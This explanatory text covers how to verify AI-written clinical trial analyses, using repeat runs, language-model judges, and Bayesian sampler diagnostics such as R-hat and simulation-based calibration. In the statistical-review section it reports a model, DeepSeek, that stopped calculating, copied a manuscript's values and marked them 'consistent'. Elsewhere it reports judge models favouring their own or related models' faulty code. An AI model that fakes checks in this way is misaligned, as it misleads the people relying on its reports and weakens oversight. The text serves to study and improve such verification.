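Much of the disagreement can arise before the statistical model runs. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six language models to combine 12 years of records on public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, identify reappointments, calculate yearly rates for each department, fit a regression and draw a graph. They ran the task 480 times, ten for each combination of model, prompting style and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Results could differ even at a temperature of zero.

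The models did best on the regression and the graph, and worst on identifying reappointments and calculating the rates. They differed in how they sorted records and treated missing values, and sometimes left out files. The output nearly always had the right columns and plausible values, so a format check would have missed most of these problems. Most runs found no significant relationship, but the regression slope was positive in some and negative in others, and a few runs could have led to a different conclusion. Cui and Alexander recommend several independent runs with models from at least two companies. Their models wrote code without seeing the results, and agents that can inspect their own work might do better.

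For the pancreatic cancer trial, this means comparing the tables that the runs feed into the Cox model. Each table should have one row per patient, with the treatment arm, the survival time and whether the patient died. If two runs have identical tables, any difference in their results must come from the model or a later step.

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a tool that finds such differences across hundreds of analyses. It uses language models to extract each decision from the code and group competing options into "forks". Two options compete if a competent analyst could not use both in the same script. The researchers applied the tool to 204 of the AI analyses of the referee data and 19 analyses by human teams, and found 317 forks. Only 17 were both contested and common, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them. The choice of standard errors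 was most strongly associated with whether an analysis supported the hypothesis.

The total of 317 forks is unstable, since repeated processing of the same input gave between about 281 and 317. The common forks were much more reliable. All 40 that more than ten analyses had reached appeared again in an independent rebuild. A statistical model based on the choices made at 36 forks predicted only about 29% of the variation in verdicts among analyses not used to fit it.

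ForkSCOPE also found that 7% to 9% of the decisions in the code did not appear in the written report. In one comparison, this share roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. Comparing only the reports can therefore miss decisions that comparing the code would reveal. For ten runs, a spreadsheet with one row per decision and one column per run is enough to compare the code.

### Tightening the specification

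Once a checker has found where two runs differ, they can use the specification to interpret the difference. If the specification settles the point, at least one run is wrong. If it leaves the point open, somebody has to decide what the analysis should do.

Suppose ten repeat runs on the pancreatic cancer data give an HR of 0.70 six times, 0.67 three times and 1.43 once. Of the 45 pairs, 27 disagree, so the inequality would imply an error rate of at least 30%. The run that gave 1.43 is wrong because it divided the hazard on standard therapy by the hazard on the new drug, which the specification rules out. The three runs that gave 0.67 adjusted for how fit the patients were at the start. The specification doesn't mention adjustment, so neither 0.67 nor 0.70 violates it.

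The statistician and clinician decide not to adjust the main analysis, and they add this to the specification. Ten new runs give 0.70 nine times and 0.67 once. The 0.67 is now an error. The inequality applies because the specification allows only one answer. Nine of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, so the error rate is at least 10%.

If the team does this with the real results in view, it may prefer the option that makes the drug look better. It is safer to find the gaps using data with shuffled arm labels, before anyone has seen the true HR. If both options remain defensible, the team should report both results and state which option it chose in advance.

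Evidence is mixed on how much a fuller specification helps. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team that had studied the referee data, and allowed them to depart from it where they saw good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's result. The choices the team had not documented did not change the conclusion.

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, found that giving a model more of the paper barely helped it match the original effect. Claude Opus 4.7 reanalysed 180 published studies five times each. Its average estimate closely matched the original effect in 24% of the studies when it had the full paper, 24% when the methods section was missing and 22% when it had only the abstract, excluding the few studies for which it produced no usable estimate.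 For some studies, the researchers had only data from a later replication, which made a close match less likely. Human analysts often get different results too. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which covered 100 published studies, 34% of independent reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance.

The two findings are compatible if most methods sections leave out the decisions that matter. A longer description helps only if it settles points on which the runs differ, so those differences are the best guide to what the specification should add.

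When many choices stay open, it helps to check how typical the reported result is. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If six of 200 AI analyses of a trial gave an HR of 0.62 or lower, a reported HR of 0.62 would have an m-value of about 0.03. In the paper, 13.5% of human teams' analyses of one immigration dataset were in the most extreme 5% of the range. An analysis with a low m-value can still be correct, but the analysts should explain why they chose it.

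### Errors that every run shares

Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. In Dobler and colleagues' sample size calculations, all ten GPT-4o sessions were wrong. Nine made the same mistake and got similar totals, all far below the correct 334 patients. The tenth gave 665 because it treated the total number of deaths as the number needed in each arm. If a checker counts the nine similar answers as agreeing, nine of the 45 pairs disagree, and the inequality shows only that the error rate is at least 10%, although it was actually 100%.

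A majority vote would have chosen a trial of about 84 patients. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had accounted for the size of the groups, it corrected its answer to between 311 and 350 in all ten sessions, but the researchers already knew what the mistake was. Newer models were less consistent. Three runs of o3 gave 84, 84 and 333, and three runs of o4-mini gave 334, 334 and 81. A majority vote would have been wrong for o3 and right for o4-mini. Comparing the two models would at least have shown that the answer needed checking.

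Voting can also fail when the answers vary a lot. Dobler and colleagues asked o4-mini to find a recurrence rate in a published paper, where it was 11.9%. With the model's web search and reasoning modes off, the most common answer was wrong: four of ten runs gave 22%, two gave the correct rate, three gave no rate and one used a different study. In the eye study, all six Chat and Code runs in which Claude wrote its own plan lost the same 184 eyes from the analysis.

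A formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of repetition. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two runs. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If each run's error has variance s², the average of K runs has an error variance of:

s² × (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

The average of n independent runs would have a variance of s² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent runs that K correlated runs are worth:

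n = K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r)

For 20 runs with a correlation of 0.95, this is 20 ÷ 19.05, or about 1.05. The other 19 runs have added almost nothing.

| Correlation between errors | 5 runs are worth | 20 runs are worth | 100 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Two runs whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.33 independent runs, which is more than 100 runs provide when the correlation is 0.95. If using a different model or a human programmer lowers the correlation to 0.5, one such attempt is more useful than dozens more runs of the first model. The formula behind these figures is exact for averages of numbers but only a rough guide for errors such as swapped arms. It applies equally to priors that several runs propose.

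The spread between runs understates the error when the runs tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.95, only 5% of the error variance shows up as differences between runs. The standard deviation between runs is then √0.05, or about 22%, of the standard deviation of the full error. If the hazard ratios from ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the full error could be about 0.045.

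A checker cannot measure this correlation from repeat runs on a new trial alone, because the shared part of the error is the same in every run. The checker can estimate it by giving the models many similar tasks with known answers, such as simulated trials, and seeing whether they make the same errors on the same tasks. Without such an estimate, it is safest to treat any number of agreeing runs of one model as little more evidence than a single run.

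### How to read the results

The checker should compare the patient counts, formula and final number from each run, since runs can agree on one and differ on another. Agreement among most runs is not enough to decide any of the cases below.

| What the runs show | What it probably means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| All runs of one model agree | The model reads the specification consistently, but may make the same mistake every time | Try a different model and a known-answer test |
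| Different models and a human programmer agree, all working from the specification | A coding error is less likely, but the specification may be wrong | Ask a clinician who did not write the specification to review it |
| One run differs from the rest | Either side may be wrong | Find the first count or line of code that differs, and check it against the specification |
| The results fall into two or three groups | The specification probably leaves a choice open | Settle the choice without looking at its effect on the HR, then start new runs |
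| The results are scattered | The task is too loosely defined, or the calculation is unstable | Run one script several times with different random seeds; if its result barely changes, tighten the specification |
| The final numbers agree but the patient counts or formulas differ | The result may not be sensitive to the difference, or errors may cancel out | Correct whatever breaks the specification, even if the HR stays the same |
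| The numbers differ only in the third decimal | Rounding, or different methods for tied death times | Accept the difference if it is within the tolerance set beforehand |

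## Using another language model as the reviewer

Song and colleagues spent hundreds of expert hours scoring 621 short programs. People use language models as reviewers, or "judges", mainly because a model can read the same material far faster.

The judge needs the same materials as a human reviewer: the specification, the code, the full log and a rubric listing criteria that the work either meets or fails. It should give a verdict on each criterion and cite the line that supports it. For the pancreatic cancer trial, a useful verdict would be "Fail: line 42 ends follow-up when the patient switches drugs, but the specification requires follow-up until death", which a person can check in a minute. A reply such as "The survival analysis is appropriate, 9/10" is not useful because it doesn't include anything a person can check.

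### When the judge could not have solved the task

In nine of ten sessions, GPT-4o planned a trial of about 84 patients when 334 were needed. If GPT-4o reviewed such a plan by redoing the calculation, it would probably get about 84 again and approve the plan. It might also reject a correct plan for 334 patients.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to mark other models on multiple-choice questions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

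Spotting a mistake can be easier than avoiding one. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), models often judged clinical reasoning more accurately than they produced it. They were right on 98% to 100% of questions about cause and effect, but only 20% to 60% when the answer depended on how several facts combined. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models and found that better solvers were generally more accurate judges.

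### Judging with and without a reference answer

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measures how much worse a judge performs without a reference answer. The questions were about solar cells, but answering them resembles clinical data analysis because it involves finding medians, counts and trends in 45,441 records. Six systems built on a small model, Qwen3-14B, gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Claude Opus 5.5 judged all the answers under three conditions.

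| What the judge received | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Question, answer and the material the system had retrieved | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |

One of the six systems wrote and ran database queries, so its answers, like a hazard ratio, came from running code. Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers when it saw only the question and answer. This fell to 26.0% when Opus also saw the query and its results, and to 0.8% when it saw the reference answer. With the query, Opus detected errors such as a mean used in place of a median, or a filter that mixed two types of cell.

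Such a review is useful, but it isn't enough to rely on. Of 1,000 answers from this system, about 526 would be right and 474 wrong. Given the query and results, Opus would approve 399 of the right answers and 123 of the wrong ones. About 24% of the approved answers would therefore be wrong, compared with 47% of all answers before review. Opus is also a much stronger model than Qwen3-14B, and a model reviewing the work of an equally strong one may do worse.

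An earlier benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), gave judges 2,000 answers, half of them correct, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy also fell without the reference answer, from 95.8% to 78.9%.

In a new trial, the specification has to serve as the reference, and a judge may not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped correct reference answers for wrong ones and found that many judges then graded from their own knowledge instead. A judge might likewise overlook a departure from an unusual specification, such as the eye study's instruction to leave out the number of injections. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges also give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. A specification that allows two methods should therefore name both.

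### Agreement between judges

Using several judges may not solve the problem. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, asked three models to label whether medical chatbot answers told the patient to manage symptoms at home, to seek medical care, or to get tests or see a specialist. The average Cohen's kappa between the models was 0.118, barely better than chance.

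Llama and OLMo had a raw agreement of 97.58% on the answers about tests and specialists, but their kappa was 0.000 because both answered "no" to nearly everything. The choice of judge could also reverse a finding. OLMo's ratings showed one chatbot recommending a medical visit more often when patients' questions lacked detail, while Qwen's showed it doing so less often, and both differences were statistically significant.

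These judges were small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and they were not reviewing statistical analyses. Models can agree much more closely when they choose from a fixed list of labels. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven models sorted 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests by format, and every pair of models agreed with a kappa above 0.9.

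Judges can agree closely and still be wrong, though. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge. Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. As with repeat runs, approval of a script by three leading models is weaker evidence than approval by three independent reviewers.

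### Preference for a model's own work

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests. Running the programs showed which verdicts were correct. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to judge wrongly that it had passed if GPT-5 had written the program than if an unrelated model had. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8.

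A model may approve its own faulty code because it still has the misunderstanding that caused the fault, rather than because it favours its own work. On another benchmark, a panel of five judges reduced self-preference but did not remove it. On a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

Model judges also favor answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked models from four older open families to choose between pairs of answers. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts, so anyone who asks a model to choose between two scripts should ask twice, once in each order.

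Epoch AI saw models prefer their own output to better human work, but *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no detectable self-preference in a comparison of three answering models. A reviewer from another model family is still the safer choice, because Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family, though slightly less likely to accept them from others.

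### Models that graded a model's review

In *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025) asked GPT-4o to review the statistical analysis plans of 15 trials against FDA guidance. GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 3 then graded those reviews. Each grader received the review, the plan, the guidance and a rubric with five criteria.

The graders gave similar scores for identifying the main outcome, describing the statistical method and assessing compliance with the guidance. But GPT-4o gave its own reviews 95% for clinical interpretability, while Grok gave them 53.3%. For constructive recommendations, GPT-4o gave them 93.3% and Grok gave them 68.3%.

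Gaps this large show that the scores depend heavily on the grader, but they don't show which grader is more accurate. GPT-4o may have favoured its own work, or Grok may be stricter with everyone. To separate these explanations, both models would also have to grade reviews written by Grok. Similar scores wouldn't prove that the graders were accurate.

The researchers read GPT-4o's reviews themselves and found errors. For one cancer trial, GPT-4o relied on an outdated version of the plan and misidentified who assessed tumour response. For an HIV vaccine trial, it reported a two-sided test where the plan specified a one-sided test. The researchers could not measure how well GPT-4o catches bad plans, because they had no access to protocols that regulators had sent back for revision.

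### A narrow task with fixed rules

In *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a better standard for comparison, a senior statistician's own calculations. They gave DeepSeek V3.2 a fixed set of rules for checking chi-square tests, which compare counts between groups, and tested it on 20 medical manuscripts.

One rule that takes no clinical judgement to apply is to use Fisher's exact test instead of a chi-square test when more than 20% of the cells in a table have an expected count below 5. Suppose a trial has three dose groups of 20 patients, and 6 of the 60 patients have a side effect. The expected number with the side effect is 20 × 6 ÷ 60 = 2 in each group. Three of the table's six cells are therefore below 5, so a chi-square test is the wrong choice.

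| What DeepSeek checked | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | 25 of 26 | 0 of 122 |
| Chi-square value | 21 of 23 | 3 of 74 |
| P-value | 15 of 17 | 1 of 80 |

These figures leave out one manuscript with 33 analyses, which DeepSeek repeatedly failed to process. Partway through, it stopped calculating, copied the values from the manuscript and marked them "consistent". In repeated runs on two other manuscripts, it skipped part of the work in two runs out of five. DeepSeek took a median of 407 seconds per manuscript, compared with 374 for the statistician, so it did not save time.

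During development, DeepSeek had also copied the authors' p-values when Fisher's test was too hard to calculate. Dong and colleagues then used it to flag where the test was needed, and a person ran the test in statistical software. People also decided whether ordered categories, such as disease stages, needed a different kind of test, because DeepSeek's judgement on this was unstable.

Narrow questions help in other fields too. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), giving a judge a rubric raised the correlation between its scores and experts' scores on financial work from 0.204 to 0.627. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single judge that assessed whole mathematical solutions agreed poorly with people, while separate judges for the final answer and for four kinds of reasoning error agreed much more closely.

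A program is a better choice than a model when it can apply the rule. A few lines of code caught the reversed conclusions that the AI auditor in Bertran and colleagues' study did not consistently catch. Models are more useful when the rule is fixed but the material is free text. For example, a model could check whether every step in the methods section has matching code, or whether each hazard ratio in the text has a unit.

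### Validating a model reviewer

Before relying on a judge, a team needs to know its miss rate (the share of wrong work it accepts) and its false alarm rate (the share of correct work it rejects). It can measure them in four steps:

1. Run the judge on a large batch of claims, then randomly pick equal numbers that it accepted and rejected.
2. Have experts score these claims without seeing the judge's verdicts.
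3. Calculate both rates, allowing for how many claims the judge accepted overall.
4. Plant errors in further scripts and count how many of each type the judge finds.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) used a similar sample of 200 answers to medical questions, balanced between the judge's two verdicts. The human scorer saw neither the verdicts nor a running tally of agreement. This matters because people who see a system's assessment first tend to agree with it even when it is wrong, as *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* explains.

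Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 claims and rejects 100. Experts score 100 of the accepted claims and find 4 wrong, then score all 100 rejected claims and find 60 wrong. Each accepted claim in the sample represents nine, so the judge probably missed about 36 errors in the full batch. It caught 60, so its miss rate is 36 ÷ 96, or about 38%. Without this weighting, the miss rate would appear to be 4 ÷ 64, or about 6%. The judge also rejected 40 of about 904 correct claims, a false alarm rate of about 4%. The estimate of 36 missed errors is based on only four found in the sample, so the true number could be anywhere from about 14 to 89.

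A single agreement figure would hide this. This judge is right about 92% of the claims, and one that accepted everything would be right about 90%. The overall pass rate can mislead too. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give a formula for how far it is from the truth:

judge's pass rate − true pass rate = (miss rate × share of work that is wrong) − (false alarm rate × share that is right)

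For the database answers in Han and colleagues' experiment, this is 0.260 × 0.474 − 0.242 × 0.526, or about −0.004. Opus marked 52.2% of the answers as correct, close to the true 52.6%, even though it misjudged about a quarter of them.

Planting errors in scripts tests whether the judge catches faults that are too rare to turn up in the sample. A judge might find 27 of 30 scripts with swapped arms but only 12 of 30 that end follow-up when patients switch drugs. In that case, a person should keep checking follow-up. The batch should include unaltered scripts so that the team can count false alarms. The test is needed even when the judge does well on ordinary material. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of earlier studies, cites one in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones.

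Dong and colleagues suggest also testing the judge on a manuscript with the authors' statistics removed and on a "trap" manuscript full of errors. For the pancreatic cancer trial, a team could delete the reported hazard ratio and see whether the judge can calculate it, then insert a wrong one and see whether the judge copies it.

Experts still have to score many analyses after a judge has been validated. A team can combine the judge's verdicts with expert scores to estimate how often a model is right. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is right no more often than the model, its verdicts can at best halve the number of expert scores needed. A team that would otherwise need experts to score 400 analyses would still need them to score at least 200, however many verdicts it collected from the judge.

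## Checking that the posterior was computed correctly

The 99% probability that the new pancreatic cancer drug helps is the share of 4,000 posterior draws in which it does, and that share is meaningful only if the draws represent the posterior. Most samplers use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces a chain of draws, each reached by a random step from the last. The software discards the early draws as warm-up because they depend on where the chain started. A properly built chain will eventually cover the posterior correctly, but there is rarely a guarantee of how long that takes. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, warn that the results of a finite run can be almost arbitrarily bad.

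A chain can settle in one part of the posterior and never reach the rest, or it can still be drifting when the run ends. Either way, the software reports a mean and a credible interval. The checks below can detect signs of these faults, starting with the ones that take the least work.

### Several chains and R-hat

The first step is to run at least four chains from widely separated starting values, because a chain that never leaves one region looks stable when viewed alone. If all the chains have converged to the posterior, they should give the same distribution.

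R-hat measures how well the chains agree:

R-hat = √[((N − 1) ÷ N × W + V) ÷ W]

N is the number of draws per chain, W is the average variance within the chains, and V is the variance of the chains' means. When the chains agree, V is close to 0 and R-hat is close to 1.

Suppose two chains of 1,000 draws each have a variance of 1, but their means are 0 and 1. The overall mean is 0.5, so V = (0.5² + 0.5²) ÷ (2 − 1) = 0.5, and:

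R-hat = √[(0.999 × 1 + 0.5) ÷ 1] ≈ 1.22

The usual limit is 1.01. In the trial, the posterior standard deviation of the log HR is about 0.13, so a gap of this size could mean that one chain centres on an HR of 0.69 and the other on 0.79.

Current software would report about 1.15 for these draws, because it splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains. Splitting also exposes a chain that drifts, since its two halves will have different means.

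Analysts used to accept R-hat values up to 1.1. By the formula above, two chains could then be about 0.65 standard deviations apart and still pass, compared with 0.2 under the stricter limit. Older versions of R-hat also missed some faults. In one of Vehtari and colleagues' simulations, one chain in four had only a third of the variance of the others, as would happen if it had not explored the extremes, and the older R-hat stayed well below 1.1. Their improved version also compares the chains by how far their draws lie from the median, which reveals the difference in spread.

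No version of R-hat can detect a region that every chain has missed. Moins, Arbel and colleagues call the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem" in *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022).

### Effective sample size of the draws

Successive draws resemble each other, so 4,000 of them contain less information than 4,000 independent draws would. The effective sample size of the draws measures how much less:

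effective sample size = number of draws ÷ (1 + 2 × sum of the correlations between draws 1, 2, 3 and more steps apart)

If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9, draws two steps apart 0.81, and so on, the correlations add up to 9. The effective sample size is the number of draws divided by 1 plus twice that sum, so the 4,000 draws are equivalent to 4,000 ÷ 19, or about 211, independent draws. This figure is unrelated to the number of patients, and a longer run raises it without adding any evidence about the drug.

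With 4,000 independent draws, the 99% probability has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points. If the draws were equivalent to only 211 independent draws, the standard error would be about 0.73 points. If a trial required a probability of 98% for success, another run of the same code could then fall below that threshold.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend a total effective sample size of at least 400 from four chains. Software usually reports one figure for the centre of the posterior and another for its tails. Both should reach 400, because the limits of a credible interval depend on the tails, where samplers are often less efficient.

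### Divergent transitions

Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian analysis, finds each new draw by simulating a path across the posterior in small steps, like a ball rolling over a curved surface. Where the surface bends too sharply for the step size, the simulated path departs from the true one and Stan reports a divergent transition. The draws tend to miss that region, which biases the estimates. Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems* warns that even a few divergences cannot be safely ignored when results must be completely reliable.

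Stan's documentation demonstrates the problem with a short program in which one parameter, y, controls the spread of nine others. Their standard deviation is about 20 when y is 6 and about 0.05 when y is −6. This gives the posterior the shape of a funnel, and a sampler step that suits the wide end is about 400 times too long for the narrow end. A clinical model can have the same shape if it lets death rates vary between hospitals, because when that variation is close to zero, every hospital's rate has to be close to the average. The usual solution is to draw the nine parameters on a standard scale and multiply them by the spread afterwards. The model is mathematically the same, but Stan's *diagnose* command then finds no problems.

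Missing priors can also cause divergences. *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors* includes a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, whose code sets no priors on the coefficients. The code ran, but 408 to 497 of the 1,000 transitions in each chain were divergent.

| Check | Usual limit | What a failure suggests | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-hat | Below 1.01 for every parameter | The chains have not reached the same distribution, perhaps because the posterior has separate peaks | Plot the chains together and see where they differ |
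| Effective sample size of the draws | At least 400 from four chains, in the centre and the tails | The chains move too slowly to give precise results | Run them for longer if R-hat is acceptable; otherwise find out why they disagree |
| Divergent transitions | None | The sampler is missing a sharply curved region | Look for missing priors and coding errors, then rewrite the model in an equivalent form |

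According to Stan's guide, such problems are almost as likely to come from a programming error as from a statistical difficulty, so the reviewer should read the code before anyone changes the sampler's settings. Common errors include parameters without priors, loops that do not match the data, and standard deviations that the code allows to be negative.

*RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) uses diagnostics like these to accept or reject programs written by small language models. A program needs to pass only five of the seven checks, so it could fail both the R-hat and divergence checks and still be accepted. That may be reasonable when exploring many possible models, but a clinical analysis should have to pass every check in the table.

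### Simulation-based calibration

Kanda and colleagues also describe a mistake in which a language model writes the variance where the software expects the standard deviation. The diagnostics can still look good, because the chains may agree perfectly on the posterior of a different model from the one specified.

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) can expose this kind of error. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out the procedure:

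1. Draw a true value for each parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using those values.
3. Fit the model to that dataset with the code under test.
4. For each parameter, count how many posterior draws are below the true value. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times.
6. Plot a histogram of the ranks and check whether it is flat.

The model must generate complete data, which a Cox model cannot do because it leaves the hazard over time unspecified. Suppose the analysis of the pancreatic cancer trial assumes a constant death rate in each arm. In the first round, the checker draws an HR of 0.81 from the prior and simulates 334 patients using it as the true value. From the simulated data, the code returns 99 independent posterior draws. Of these, 37 are below 0.81, so the rank is 37. If the computation is correct, the true value behaves like one more draw from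 the posterior, so every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely.

After 1,000 rounds, each bar in a 20-bar histogram should contain about 50 ranks. With correct code, 99% of bars will contain between about 33 and 68, but nearly one test in five will still have at least one bar outside that range. The overall shape therefore matters more than any single bar.

| Shape of the histogram | What is wrong with the posterior | Effect in the trial |
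|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | It is too narrow, or the draws are correlated | The credible interval is too short |
| Humped in the middle | It is too wide | The credible interval is too long |
| Sloping up to the right | Its values are too low | The drug looks better than it is |
| Sloping down to the right | Its values are too high | The drug looks worse than it is |

Correlated draws can cause a U shape, so the checker thins the chain first. If 4,000 draws carry as much information as 400 independent ones, keeping every tenth draw removes most of the correlation.

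The variance mistake would show up in the ranks of the standard deviation. If the true value is 20, the faulty code will estimate about 4.5, because 4.5 squared is about 20. Nearly every posterior draw will be too low, so the ranks will cluster at the right-hand end of the histogram. The histogram for the treatment effect might still be flat, so the checker needs a separate histogram for each parameter.

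Drawing the true HRs from the prior tests a Bayesian analysis better than planting the same HR every time. With HRs drawn from the prior, 95% credible intervals from correct code include the true value 95% of the time on average. If the checker always planted an HR of 0.4, only about 85% of the intervals would include it, because the trial's prior pulls estimates towards 1. This lower coverage has little effect on the average when HRs are drawn from the prior, because values that extreme are rare.

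Talts and colleagues tried SBC on a well-known analysis of coaching programmes in eight schools, whose posterior has the funnel shape described above. The histogram showed that the sampler overestimated the variation between schools. After they rewrote the model in its equivalent form, the histogram was flat.

The main drawback is the number of refits. Their examples used 1,000 or 10,000 simulated datasets, which at a minute per fit would take about 17 hours or seven days on a single processor. Even a few simulations can reveal a gross error, so it makes sense to start with 20 and continue only if nothing looks wrong.

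### Errors that leave the histogram flat

A program that ignored the data and returned the prior would pass SBC on every parameter. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) catch this fault by also ranking the likelihood of the simulated data at the true parameter values among its likelihoods at the draws. If the program ignores the data, the true values will usually fit the simulated data better than the draws do. In their test, this check exposed the fault after a handful of simulations.

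Smaller losses of data are much harder to find. When the program ignored one of three data points, the likelihood ranks revealed the error after about 20 simulations. When it ignored one of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000. SBC would therefore be unlikely to detect one missing patient out of 334, but a row count would reveal it immediately.

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) is much better at finding errors in complicated formulas. Modrák and colleagues tested three proposals from Stan users for coding a set of probabilities in increasing order. One had an exponent that was off by one. Its results were only slightly biased and would probably have looked fine to a reader, but SBC exposed the error, and the ranks became uniform after the correction. In this case, the ranks of one parameter revealed the problem sooner than the likelihood did.

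Flat histograms for individual parameters also do not prove that the code gets the relationship between them right. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which ran 999 simulations to check a model of decision-making, states this limit. It would matter, for example, in a trial that estimated the probability that a drug both prolongs life and avoids serious side effects. In such a trial, the checker can rank the combined quantity as well.

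SBC tests the code across all the datasets that are plausible under the prior, and some of these may look nothing like the real one. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for use once the real data are available. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains, the checker draws the true values from the fitted posterior, simulates new data from them, and refits the model to the real and simulated data together. The ranks should again be uniform. This tests whether the sampler works near the values that the trial data support.

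### AI4BayesCode

*AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) combines many such checks in a system that turns a plain-language description of a Bayesian model into a working sampler. An AI agent divides the model into blocks and assigns each one to a ready-made sampling algorithm, so the agent doesn't have to write the most difficult algorithms from scratch.

The first checks happen before the agent writes any code. If the user has left out a prior, the system offers several options. It then presents the model's formulas, a diagram of how the quantities depend on each other, and a summary table, and asks the user to confirm them. In one example, a user requested a regression that selects the most useful variables. The system asked whether the coefficients of the rejected variables should be exactly zero or close to zero, since these are different models. A wrong answer would be hard to catch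 later because the remaining checks compare the code with the model that the user confirmed.

Once the code exists, it has to pass three stages:

1. It must compile.
2. It must pass 26 code checks. These look for wrongly parameterised distributions, parameters that the code never updates, and other errors that would not cause a crash. They also compare any derivatives the agent wrote with automatically calculated ones.
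3. It must run properly on simulated data. After a 10-step trial, the system runs two chains and requires an R-hat below 1.05 for every parameter. It also checks the effective sample size of the draws and compares the data with the model's predictions.

If the code fails at any stage, the agent revises it and tries again, up to five times by default. The run-time checks are fairly loose. They require two chains and an R-hat limit of 1.05, which is weaker than requiring four chains and 1.01, and they could pass 8,000 draws that carry only as much information as 40 independent ones.

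Zou and colleagues tested the system with Claude Opus 4.7 on 136 models, including regressions, survey models and epidemic models. All 136 samplers passed validation within five attempts. The researchers then simulated 100 datasets for each model and, on each dataset, ran one chain from the new sampler and one from an established reference sampler. They calculated R-hat across the two chains, so a value near 1 meant that two separately written programs had found the same posterior. For each model, they took the highest R-hat of any parameter in each dataset, then the median of those values over the 100 datasets. The median was at or below 1.01 for 135 models and about 1.04 for the other, a difficult network model.

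Three of the 135 had no reference sampler, so their figures do not measure agreement with another program. Almost half of the datasets could also have results worse than the median. Even when two programs agree, their intervals may not contain the true values. For a regression called mesquite, the 95% credible intervals from both programs contained them only 56% of the time.

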